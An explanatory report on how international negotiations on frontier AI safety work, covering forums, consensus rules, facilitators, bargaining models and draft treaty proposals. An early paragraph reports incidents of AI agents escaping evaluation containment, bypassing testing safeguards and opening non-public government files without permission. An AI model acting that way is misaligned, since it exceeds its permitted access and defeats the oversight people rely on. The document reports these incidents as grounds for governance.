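# International negotiations on frontier AI safety and the use of facilitators to break deadlock

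## How international negotiations are run

In international negotiations on frontier AI safety, governments try to agree on rules or common practices for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. The talks take place in UN meetings, at summits, and in bilateral channels such as the one between the United States and China. A model at the frontier this year will probably be ordinary in two years, and governments tend to use the term without defining it precisely. For example, twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) without defining the models they wanted to control.

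Governments broadly agree on what worries them. The signatories of that call wrote that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission, and they repeated a warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage it. They had actual incidents to draw on. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that OpenAI disclosed that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António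 Guterres adds concerns about power shifting from states to a few companies and people, and about the use of AI in weapons. Washington and Beijing also worry that an AI incident, or a misunderstanding about one, could escalate into a national security crisis, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Governments would negotiate an agreement on these dangers using procedures that diplomats developed over decades of talks on trade, arms, health and climate. Much of the practical guidance below comes from the climate talks. It covers how meetings are run and is not evidence of what states would accept on AI.

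### From mandate to entry into force

A negotiation starts with the choice of a forum, which determines who takes part and how they make decisions. The UN General Assembly has 193 members and can decide by vote. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has 128 parties and decides only by consensus. A summit includes whichever governments the host invites. States therefore often argue about the venue because it affects the result, and a state that expects to lose in one forum will press for another.

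The forum then needs a mandate, the decision that sets what it may negotiate, by when, and whether the result may be legally binding. Delegations argue over each word of a mandate because the wording limits every later stage. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate" on a possible weapons accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. Any delegation that opposes a treaty can cite that wording during the two years of talks.

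Rules of procedure come next. They set who may speak, whether observers may sit in, what majority carries a decision, and whether a vote is possible if consensus fails. A state can use these rules to stall. Diplomats quoted in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) blamed Russian procedural objections for the cancellation of several formal meetings in the same week of weapons talks.

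Delegations start negotiating a text only after that. The first version, often called a zero draft, comes either from states, which submit competing proposals, or from the people running the talks. Delegations go through it line by line and propose changes, putting whatever they cannot settle in square brackets. An invented sentence shows the form: "Developers [shall] [should] report serious incidents [to an independent body] [within 15 days]." The choice between "shall" and "should" decides whether the duty is binding. The other brackets surround words that some delegations want and others would delete. Where the disagreement is larger, the draft lists alternative paragraphs as numbered options. Early rounds usually make a text longer, because a delegation can add a bracket without conceding anything but has to make a concession to give one up.

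A hall with more than a hundred delegations is a poor place to remove brackets, so the work moves into smaller and smaller rooms. LRI (2025), a charity that gives legal advice to climate negotiators from poorer countries, sets out the sequence used in the climate talks:

- The plenary is the formal meeting of everyone, for general statements, the agenda and final decisions.
- Contact groups negotiate particular agenda items.
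- Informal consultations take up a single issue, often one whose outcome is less certain.
- "Informal informals" are for breaking deadlocks.
- "Friends of the chair" are a handful of delegates whom the chair picks to try out a compromise.

Unofficial documents called non-papers circulate alongside these meetings. They let a government suggest new wording without committing to it as a position, which is especially useful when the discussion has moved beyond a delegate's instructions from the capital.

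If brackets still remain after this, the chair may write a chair's text, a draft on the chair's own responsibility that replaces the competing proposals with one clean version. Each delegation then has to decide whether it can accept the draft, rather than which wording it prefers. Delegations may refuse to use the draft as a basis for their work, and a chair who tries this too early may not get a second chance.

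Adoption fixes the text of a treaty but does not yet bind anybody. A government that signs is obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. States consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty under their domestic law, and in the United States the constitutional route for treaties requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024 with a low threshold. According to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*, the convention enters into force three months after five states ratify it, including at least three Council members. Negotiators who want a treaty to start quickly set the number low, while those who fear being bound when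 a rival stays out want a higher number or a requirement that particular states ratify.

### Consensus, votes and opt-in texts

Most UN bodies prefer to adopt texts by consensus, which means without a vote and with no formal objection. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, brings down the gavel. Consensus does not require everyone to approve. Better Climate Governance (2021) advises chairs of climate meetings to explain that a party may state strong opposition for the record and then "stand aside", an option many delegates overlook. A single state that refuses to stand aside can stop the text, however many others support it. This gives every government some protection against rules it never accepted, but it also means that an agreement can go no further than the least willing state allows.

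Under the silence procedure, a chair or president circulates a text with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed if nobody objects in time. The General Assembly relied on this procedure in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall, and its rules from that period are unusually explicit. The Assembly's president set the minimum period at 72 hours in a note to members (Muhammad-Bande, 2020). Under the April version of the instructions, a state could object by sending the president a letter or diplomatic note (United Nations, 2020). If no state objected, the president confirmed adoption. Otherwise he announced that the silence had been broken, and an earlier version of the instructions allowed him to return the draft, with the objections, to its sponsors or facilitators (United Nations, 2020). Any state could also ask for a vote during or after the silence period, so a single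 objection could block adoption by silence without ending the text's chances.

A silence procedure requires those who object to a text to act. In a meeting, a reluctant delegate can keep text in brackets by not agreeing to remove them. Under a silence procedure, the same delegate must persuade their government to send a written objection before a deadline, knowing that others may learn who sent it. A government with mild doubts may well decide that this is not worth the trouble, but one with serious doubts will object.

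Deciding by vote instead of consensus removes each state's power to block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and important ones by two thirds. Two thirds is also the default at treaty conferences under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, though a conference may choose another rule. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes a 2025 meeting that used both methods. Members adopted by consensus the resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They then adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, by 114 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against the second text, which it could have blocked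 if consensus had been required.

An outvoted state can still explain its vote or ask for a separate vote on a paragraph it dislikes. Delegations in the Assembly's disarmament committee asked for 160 votes on proposals or parts of them in a single session, and 49 of the committee's 63 drafts went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In the same session, a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states in law, so the majority could not oblige these four nuclear powers to comply. A majority on frontier AI would have much the same problem if it left out the countries where the leading developers work.

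Governments can also avoid the question of who may block an agreement by writing an opt-in declaration, a non-binding text that takes effect among those who sign. The leaders' call of September 2026 is one, and it remains open for endorsement. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch. Their absence did not delay it. An objecting state can do little more than stay away or lobby others to do so. The drawback is limited coverage, because governments that ignore the declaration have nothing to do under it.

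### Chairs, facilitators, mediators and secretariats

The chair of a negotiation opens meetings, gives delegates the floor, rules on points of order and puts the text forward for adoption. A facilitator consults delegations and drafts compromise wording without arguing for his or her own country. One person often does both jobs, which is why diplomats use the titles loosely. Two people who share the work are called co-chairs or co-facilitators. In talks under the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, chairs steer the standing bodies, while co-chairs and co-facilitators manage the contact groups and smaller meetings beneath them.

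A mediator does similar work, but is usually an outsider whom the parties to a dispute accept and who talks to each of them privately rather than presiding over a meeting. Presiding officers and mediators use some of the same methods. Better Climate Governance (2023) recommends that presiding officers learn to shuttle between delegations at an impasse, and notes that professional mediators hold private sessions with each party for the same purpose. CDKN's *Building Consensus in the UNFCCC* (2013), a text for climate negotiators, likens a facilitator, who temporarily sets personal biases aside, to a mediator or an arbitrator. Unlike an arbitrator, whose decision the parties have agreed to obey, a facilitator can impose nothing, so the second comparison goes too far.

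The secretariat is the permanent staff, who prepare documents, book rooms, keep the record, advise on the rules and often draft for the chair. *Presiding Officers*, a chapter in Joanna Depledge's book on the organisation of the climate talks, describes presiding officers and the secretariat as jointly responsible for the smooth conduct of a negotiation. The chapter opens with a remark by Veit Koester, who chaired the talks on a biosafety protocol, that the chair's real task ranges from "spiritual adviser or psychologist" to "dictator".

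In the General Assembly, the Assembly's president appoints facilitators, normally from among the ambassadors in New York. The president usually picks two, from different regions or levels of income. Sometimes this pairing is a formal requirement. IISD (2014) reported that the resolution on preparations for a development finance conference called for one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the president chose the ambassadors of Norway and Guyana. More often the pairing is customary. The United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* lists Finland and Morocco for the 2026 review of the counter-terrorism strategy, and Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* records that the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that designed the AI panel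 and the Global Dialogue. A pair reassures each large group of states that somebody who understands its concerns is helping to write the draft, and gives a nervous delegation a choice of whom to approach.

Facilitators have wide freedom to shape a text but cannot adopt it. They set the timetable, collect views, write the zero draft, revise it, suggest bridging language and decide when to test it. For a political declaration on disaster risk, listed in the United Nations' *Open-ended informal consultative process on Oceans and the Law of the Sea*, the co-facilitators circulated a roadmap dated 12 January and a zero draft dated 6 March, so delegations had about eight weeks to give their views before there was a text to amend. The content of that first draft matters because someone has to argue for each later change. But delegations can stop cooperating with a facilitator they no longer trust,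 and a facilitator can do very little if half of them do so.

### Work between sessions

Formal sessions often last only a week or two. The work a body does between them, including consultations, drafting and expert meetings, is called inter-sessional work. It gives delegates time to take a proposal home and return with new instructions, which they can rarely do in the last hours of a session. Specialists can examine a technical question before governments take positions on it. Ambassadors can also ask privately what the other side would need without seeming to offer it.

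Small delegations and outside observers are the most likely to miss meetings. The UNFCCC advises organisers to hold no more than six meetings at once, even at formal sessions, but a delegation of two or three people cannot cover six. Between sessions, delegates have to pay for travel or join video calls at inconvenient hours, and the same few officials usually handle other issues as well. Informal consultations can be closed to observers, including civil society groups and companies, and the most informal ones are for states only. Attendance counts are hard to find, so the claim that small states drop out first is an inference from these conditions, but it fits what leaders say about AI. At the summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no chance to give their perspective on rules that affect them, and Guterres noted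 that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

Expert meetings favour states with more experts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A technical annex drafted between sessions will probably reflect the experience of high-income countries, and delegations that did not help draft it may reopen it in the plenary.

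### Treaties, declarations and technical arrangements

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, but those duties can be narrow. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts activities that protect national security, and it does not explicitly cover private companies' use of AI except where they act for public bodies, leaving each state to decide how far to bind them (Computer Weekly, *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*). Private companies build most frontier models, and governments worry about these models largely for security reasons, so much of frontier AI safety falls into those two gaps.

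A political declaration is not legally binding, but leaders who sign one put their reputations behind it, and others can quote it back to them. Summits produce many declarations because governments can agree on them in weeks without parliamentary approval. The hard details are left for later. For example, the September call asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but does not specify the thresholds.

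Technical arrangements are agreements among officials, regulators or standards bodies on how to do a particular task, such as testing a model or reporting an incident. In March 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital communications, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Bilel Jamoussi, a senior ITU standards official, argued that standards are the most practical place to begin. Standards can spread through markets without ratification, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The choice of benchmark is also political, because whoever writes the test has a large say in what counts as safe.

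### Where talks on frontier AI stand in December 2026

No forum is publicly known to hold a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on frontier AI. When the Barbados summit, which was never meant to adopt a treaty, closed on 23 November, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The General Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, are to reach "common understandings on priority areas", not a treaty (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, *World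 AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), but founding an organisation does not commit them to limits on frontier models. The United States and China have discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, and none has been agreed since.

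## Why talks deadlock and what a facilitator can change

Talks deadlock when no proposed text is acceptable to every party whose consent the rules require. Sometimes no such text exists, because at least one government prefers no agreement to any version the others could accept. In other cases, an acceptable text exists but nobody has found it or dared to propose it. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, calls it a "true bargaining tragedy" when governments walk away from a deal that all of them would have preferred to none.

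A facilitator can do a great deal to help governments find an agreement they would all accept, but very little if no such agreement exists. It is hard to tell from outside which is the problem, because a government may refuse a proposal either as a bluff or because it has reached its real limit. Lamanauskas's judgement that binding global rules on AI are essentially out of reach is consistent with either explanation.

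### The arithmetic of consensus

Consensus is hard to reach even among governments that mostly agree. If each of the 128 parties to the CCW independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. If each had a 95 percent chance of accepting, the chance of consensus would be about one in 700. For a 90 percent chance of consensus, each government would have to be about 99.92 percent likely to accept.

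Most governments coordinate in blocs, so their decisions are not independent. Tallberg explains that blocs simplify talks under consensus by splitting them into two stages. Members first settle a common position, and then the blocs' representatives negotiate with each other. If the 128 states formed five blocs whose members always decided together, and each bloc was 99 percent likely to accept, the chance of consensus would rise to 95 percent. But a bloc's position is a compromise, and a spokesperson who wants to change a line may have to reopen it with dozens of governments. If that made each bloc only 80 percent likely to accept, the chance of consensus would be about 33 percent.

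Blocs can also want opposite things. If one will accept a text only with inspections and another only without them, both versions will fail, however many states support each. The chair can't rely on averages here and has to know what each bloc would want in exchange for giving way.

Tallberg notes that unanimity also encourages ambitious governments to hold out in the hope that others will offer them something in return for their consent. Even a government that likes a text can threaten to block it.

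### How governments miss a deal they would accept

Governments guard their authority closely, yet they commonly give one of their number a great deal of control as chair. Tallberg argues that they do so because bargaining without a chair goes wrong in predictable ways. In his later book, *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, he calls these agenda failure, negotiation failure and representation failure.

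Agenda failure means that talks make no progress because the agenda keeps shifting, or is overcrowded or underdeveloped. It can happen even when everyone has clear preferences. In an invented example, three delegations vote on three options for AI developers. The first delegation ranks them reporting, testing, licensing; the second ranks them testing, licensing, reporting; and the third ranks them licensing, reporting, testing. Reporting beats testing by two votes to one, testing beats licensing, and licensing beats reporting, so every option loses to another. A chair can end the cycle by fixing the order of votes, but this also decides the result, because the option left out of the first vote will win the second.

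Negotiation failure happens when governments conceal what they would accept. A government that reveals the least it would accept invites others to offer no more than that, so each government exaggerates how much its own concessions would hurt it and plays down the value of what it receives. When all do this, the range of possible agreements looks smaller than it is and may seem empty. The third problem, representation failure, happens when a group has not settled who speaks for it to outsiders. In talks on frontier AI, the outsiders would include the companies that build the models.

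Governments give the chair a task to match each problem: managing the agenda, brokering compromises and representing the group. Tallberg allows that the parties could instead do these jobs themselves as the need arises, or bring in somebody from outside.

### A package that neither side would offer

In an invented example of what a broker can achieve, two blocs are negotiating over inspections of AI developers and over access to advanced technology. The numbers are each bloc's gains or losses compared with having no agreement.

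| Issue | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | +6 | −4 |
| Access to technology | −4 | +6 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If the talks take up the two issues separately, bloc B vetoes inspections and bloc A vetoes access to technology, even though each bloc would gain 2 from accepting both. Separate contact groups could work on these issues for years without result, because neither group has anything to offer the bloc that loses on its issue.

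Both blocs have reason to hide the trade, so the people in the room may not notice it. Suppose A, hoping for softer terms, claims that it would lose 7 rather than 4 by sharing technology, and B makes the same claim about inspections. Going by those claims, the package would leave each bloc worse off by 1, and both delegations would report home that the gap was too wide.

A facilitator can meet each bloc alone and ask whether it would accept the thing it dislikes in exchange for the thing it wants. The facilitator needs only an honest yes or no from each, not the numbers. If both say yes, the facilitator can put inspections and access into one draft under his or her own name. Neither bloc then has to make the first offer, and neither weakens its public position if the draft fails. Tallberg, citing the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius, explains that disclosure becomes less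 risky because a trusted third party can pass on only the information that will not hurt the side that gave it.

However, a bloc that expects the facilitator to adjust the terms may exaggerate in private too. The trade also depends on the blocs having different priorities. If each bloc gained only 3 from the issue it cared about and still lost 4 on the other, the package would leave each of them worse off by 1, and confidential listening would not produce an agreement.

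### Working from a single text

How a facilitator presents a possible package matters. Under the single negotiating text method, a mediator writes one draft and asks each side what is wrong with it. Nobody has to accept the draft or make a concession yet. The mediator revises it in response, repeats the process until further changes stop helping, and only then asks each side for a yes or no. Simmons credits the method to the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, and describes how US President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel. Tallberg lists single texts, along with taking issues in a planned order, among the devices that Howard Raiffa and other bargaining theorists proposed for complicated talks. A chair's text serves the same purpose in a UN meeting.

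Camp David is weaker evidence for facilitators than it seems, because Carter led a superpower that could offer both countries aid and security support. Scholars of negotiation call this structural leadership, which Tallberg describes as producing agreement through arm-twisting and side-payments. An ambassador appointed by the president of the General Assembly has no such resources and can only propose a better draft.

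The facilitator often relies on the secretariat to write that draft. *A Special Relationship* (Depledge, 2007) says the chair and secretariat in the climate talks depend on each other, because the secretariat has the knowledge and the chair has the political authority to use it. Secretariat staff therefore work behind what Depledge calls a "veil of legitimacy", with the chair taking responsibility for what they contribute. Governments might reject a paragraph from international officials but consider it if it came from a chair they chose.

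### Cheating and holding out

A package deal can have attractive terms and still fail because one side expects the other to break it. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that in almost every attempt at cooperation, governments must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt and then enforce the one they chose.

In his model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one but would take either over nothing, and the bargaining lasts until one of them gives in. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. When both states lose equally from having no cooperation, a deal is enforceable if

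r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]

where r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future, Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating, a is what a cheat earns per year until then, c is each side's yearly loss without cooperation, and s is the yearly benefit to the side that gets less from the deal.

For illustration, suppose cooperation produces a total benefit of 1 a year, with a = 1.2, c = 0.2 and r = 0.1. A deal that splits the benefit 0.7 to 0.3 is enforceable if each side can detect cheating within about 4.4 years. With an even split, detection can take up to 6.9 years, because the side that would otherwise get 0.3 has more to lose by cheating. The exact years mean little because the inputs are invented, but fairer terms and faster detection can partly substitute for each other, and a facilitator has some influence over the terms.

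If no deal would be enforceable, governments have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still attend meetings. Fearon finds some support for this in the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors would be sure to spy. The two countries discussed a ban on all nuclear tests for six years but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban, which appealed to them because each could detect atmospheric tests without entering the other's territory. Satellites later made it possible to monitor limits on missiles, and the two sides then argued mostly about which missiles to count.

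Monitoring was not the only obstacle. Fearon quotes a 1955 memo in which Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to give in first, so a facilitator who brought him a perfect inspection scheme would probably still have failed to get an agreement.

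This kind of holding out gets worse when governments expect an agreement to last. In Fearon's model, if neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what one of the states would receive under its better and worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without cooperation. With x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the expected delay is four years. If governments care more about the future, so that r falls to 0.05, it becomes eight. A longer view makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also makes it more worthwhile to fight over the terms.

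Trade talks show the same pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. Fearon writes that deadlines the negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. In the Uruguay Round, which began in the 1980s, the United States and the European Community let even the deadlines set by Congress pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. A facilitator's timetable is therefore unlikely to win concessions from a government that believes it can extend the talks. A facilitator may do better to propose an agreement that expires or comes up for review after a few years, because less then depends on the first terms. But a shorter agreement also gives each side less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

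In talks among many states, most can also threaten to go ahead without a state that is holding out. France and Germany pressured Britain this way during negotiations on the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty on the European market. The threat works only on states whose participation isn't essential to the agreement, so neither the United States nor China has much to fear from it in talks on frontier AI.

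### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Rival governments care about each other's results as well as their own. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes how this can lead states with compatible goals into competition and even war. An AI model that finds software flaws could create such a dilemma, because a country could use it to repair its own networks or to break into another country's.

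The dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also easier if defence has the advantage over attack and if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The software-flaw example does not meet the last condition well, because rivals cannot easily tell whether the model is meant for defence or attack.

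A simple formula, made up for illustration, combines rivalry with the fear of cheating:

net value = own gain − w × rival's gain − q × L

Here w is the weight a government puts on its rival's gain, q is the chance of an undetected violation, and L is the loss it would cause. Each bloc gains 2 from the package above. If w is 0.5 and L is 10, the net value for each is 2 − 1 − 10q, which is positive only if q is below 0.1. Both blocs would reject the package if they thought the chance of an undetected violation was 15 percent, even though each would gain 2 if everyone complied.

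| Weight on rival's gain (w) | Package has positive value if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1 | no value of q is low enough |

At w = 1, no such package has a positive value for both sides, however the gains are divided. Each side's net value is its own gain minus the other's gain minus qL, so the two values add up to −2qL, which cannot be above zero. At lower weights, the division does matter. If w is 0.5 and the sides share a total gain of 4, each needs more than about 1.3 even with no risk of cheating, so a lopsided deal can fail where an equal one would pass.

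Fearon thinks people are too quick to blame concern about relative gains. In his view, it blocks an agreement only when states cannot promise not to use today's advantage to extract more later and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of power. Where such a division is possible, the real difficulty may be ordinary bargaining. This is useful to facilitators because they can influence how the gains are divided. But it is difficult to see how anyone could divide the benefits of an AI agreement precisely enough to preserve that balance when governments do not know what the next generation of models will do.

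A facilitator has little direct influence over the other terms. Good drafting does not make a rival less threatening, and q depends largely on monitoring, including technical methods whose usefulness varies with what the agreement covers.

### What better management can change

A facilitator can supply information, draft text and put the issues in a sensible order, but these do not by themselves change what governments want. A good facilitator may break a deadlock that comes from concealment or a badly organised agenda, but will probably fail if it comes from incompatible interests, and governments will then have to wait for something outside the talks to change.

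There is some evidence that how talks are run affects their outcome, apart from the parties' power and interests. In *The 'power of process'*, Kai Monheim compares the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, which broke down, with the Cancún summit a year later, which reached agreement. He argues that power and interests stayed largely constant between the two, and that changes in how the hosts and the UN ran the talks explain much of the difference. The comparison is sensible because the issue and the participants were nearly the same. However, the public failure at Copenhagen may by itself have made governments more willing to compromise at Cancún. Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's longer study argues that he pays too little attention to culture and personality. If a chair's temperament explains part of the success, other chairs can't expect the same results from copying the method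 alone.

Research on trade gives more weight to conditions outside the talks. Fraga (2016) tested three hypotheses from the political scientist John Odell (2009) on the World Trade Organization (WTO) conferences in Cancún and Hong Kong. The cases supported two of them: governments changed their negotiating strategies when their best alternative to an agreement changed, and these new strategies helped to overcome deadlocks. A facilitator can encourage a new strategy, but rarely controls what a government could get without an agreement.

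*Chairing a WTO Negotiation* (Odell, 2005) reports that researchers had published very little on which techniques worked for mediating deadlocks, and that WTO members also gave chairs only a limited role in doing so. Trust is part of the reason for that limited role. Walker and Biedenkopf, who studied UN climate talks, argue that governments let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate on substance only when they are confident in the chair's competence and good faith. So governments that suspect each other, which most need a mediator, may be the least likely to give one enough freedom to mediate.

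Interests may also change during talks. Wolfe (2010), writing about impasses at the WTO, argues that deliberation can produce learning and new shared understandings. This seems plausible for frontier AI, where many governments have only recently begun to form a view. If a delegation learns at an expert meeting that inspections need not expose its companies' secrets, it may rate the harm from inspections at 2 rather than 4. Such a change is less plausible for a government that understands the issue well and wants to stay ahead of a rival.

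### Bias, hidden power and vague texts

Critics object that a facilitator has interests too. Tallberg quotes Raiffa's description of the intervenor as "another player in the game", and expects chairs to use their position for private gain where they can. His evidence comes from the European Union, where the presidency of the Council, the body in which member governments meet, rotated every six months. In six cases between 1999 and 2002, he found that governments in the chair made the talks more efficient and also steered the results towards their own preferences. He deliberately chose presidencies with strong preferences, since their influence would be easier to trace, so the cases show that chairs can steer an outcome but not how often they do. In separate work on the presidency as a broker, he found both effects again when Germany and France held the chair.

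This objection has decent replies. Mediators are seldom neutral, and many scholars now think that a mediator with a stake in the result may be more effective. The consensus rule also protects the other parties, because a chair can tilt a text only within the range of outcomes that all of them prefer to no agreement. Pairing co-facilitators from different regions limits the bias of either one, though both may want an agreement of any kind.

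Hidden power is harder to deal with. A facilitator knows things that the delegations do not, including what each of them said in private, and nobody can fully check how he or she uses that knowledge. Governments could demand more openness, but delegations will confide very little in a facilitator who has to report every conversation. Close attention from governments is not a dependable safeguard either. Blavoukos expected chairs who pursued their own agendas to fail when the subject was important and disputed, since delegations should then be most watchful, but in four highly polarised UN negotiations two of the chairs failed and two succeeded. Facilitators do have some reason for restraint, however. Blavoukos and Bourantonis trace their power partly to undisclosed information and partly to political capital, which depends on legitimacy and support, and a facilitator caught misusing a confidence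 is likely to lose both.

Another criticism is that facilitators produce texts so vague that they settle nothing. Suppose bloc A wants inspections and bloc B wants companies to report on themselves. The facilitator writes "appropriate oversight" and both blocs accept, but the argument starts again when somebody has to apply the words. The draft has probably made q in the formula worse, because nobody can detect a violation if the parties never agreed what one would be.

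Defenders of vague texts say such wording keeps governments talking. Fearon suggests that scholars should pay more attention to international regimes as forums for bargaining, where repeated rounds create precedents and make failure more politically damaging. On that view, a weak first text can be worth having, but its value depends on whether it sets up further work. The phrase "appropriate oversight" alone lets both blocs claim that they won, but adding "as defined by a technical body by next June" gives somebody a task and a deadline.

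## What a frontier AI safety agreement would have to settle

An agreement more specific than a call for "appropriate oversight" would have to settle which models and computers it covers, what developers must do or stop doing, and who checks compliance. It would also have to settle what happens after a breach, which states must join before it takes effect, and what states without frontier developers get for joining. No government is known to have formally proposed a text that answers all these questions, but researchers have written several.

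*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, and want to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the halt might have to last decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers may build large models unless auditors find the risk unacceptable.

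Both proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scher and colleagues also count computing capacity in units of one H100, an AI chip from Nvidia.

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Training above 10²² FLOP, chip clusters larger than 16 H100s, and some research | Models above a compute threshold that national AI safety institutes set and revise |
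| What is required or forbidden | Approval for training above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴ | Audits of models, security and management, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Who checks | A technical body, with inspectors from the United States and China | Safety institutes for models and accredited private auditors for the rest |
| What follows a breach | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Each state enforces the rules at home |
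| Who must join | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The United States and China at least |
| What other states receive | AI chips and permitted uses of AI, under supervision | A share of AI's benefits, and trade incentives |

The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would forbid training it, while Scholefield and colleagues would let training continue until auditors object. Their treaty therefore depends on good tests, and they admit that testing is immature. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's results, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Safety institutes may also be able to examine sensitive models only in their own countries, in which case the United States would have to trust Chinese results on Chinese models, and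 vice versa.

Counting computation avoids these problems, but it also covers many harmless models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025.

Both proposals would cover military AI, which the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though they concede that other parties may think this unfair.

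### Breach, membership and exit

Neither proposal includes a convincing response to a breach by the United States or China. Sanctions and threats of disruption may restrain a small state, but they are much riskier to use against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues would gather chips at declared sites, partly because other states could then disable them more easily, but a government that fears attack is unlikely to welcome that.

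In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A stronger arrangement would give signatories digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for something like this but doesn't rely on it.

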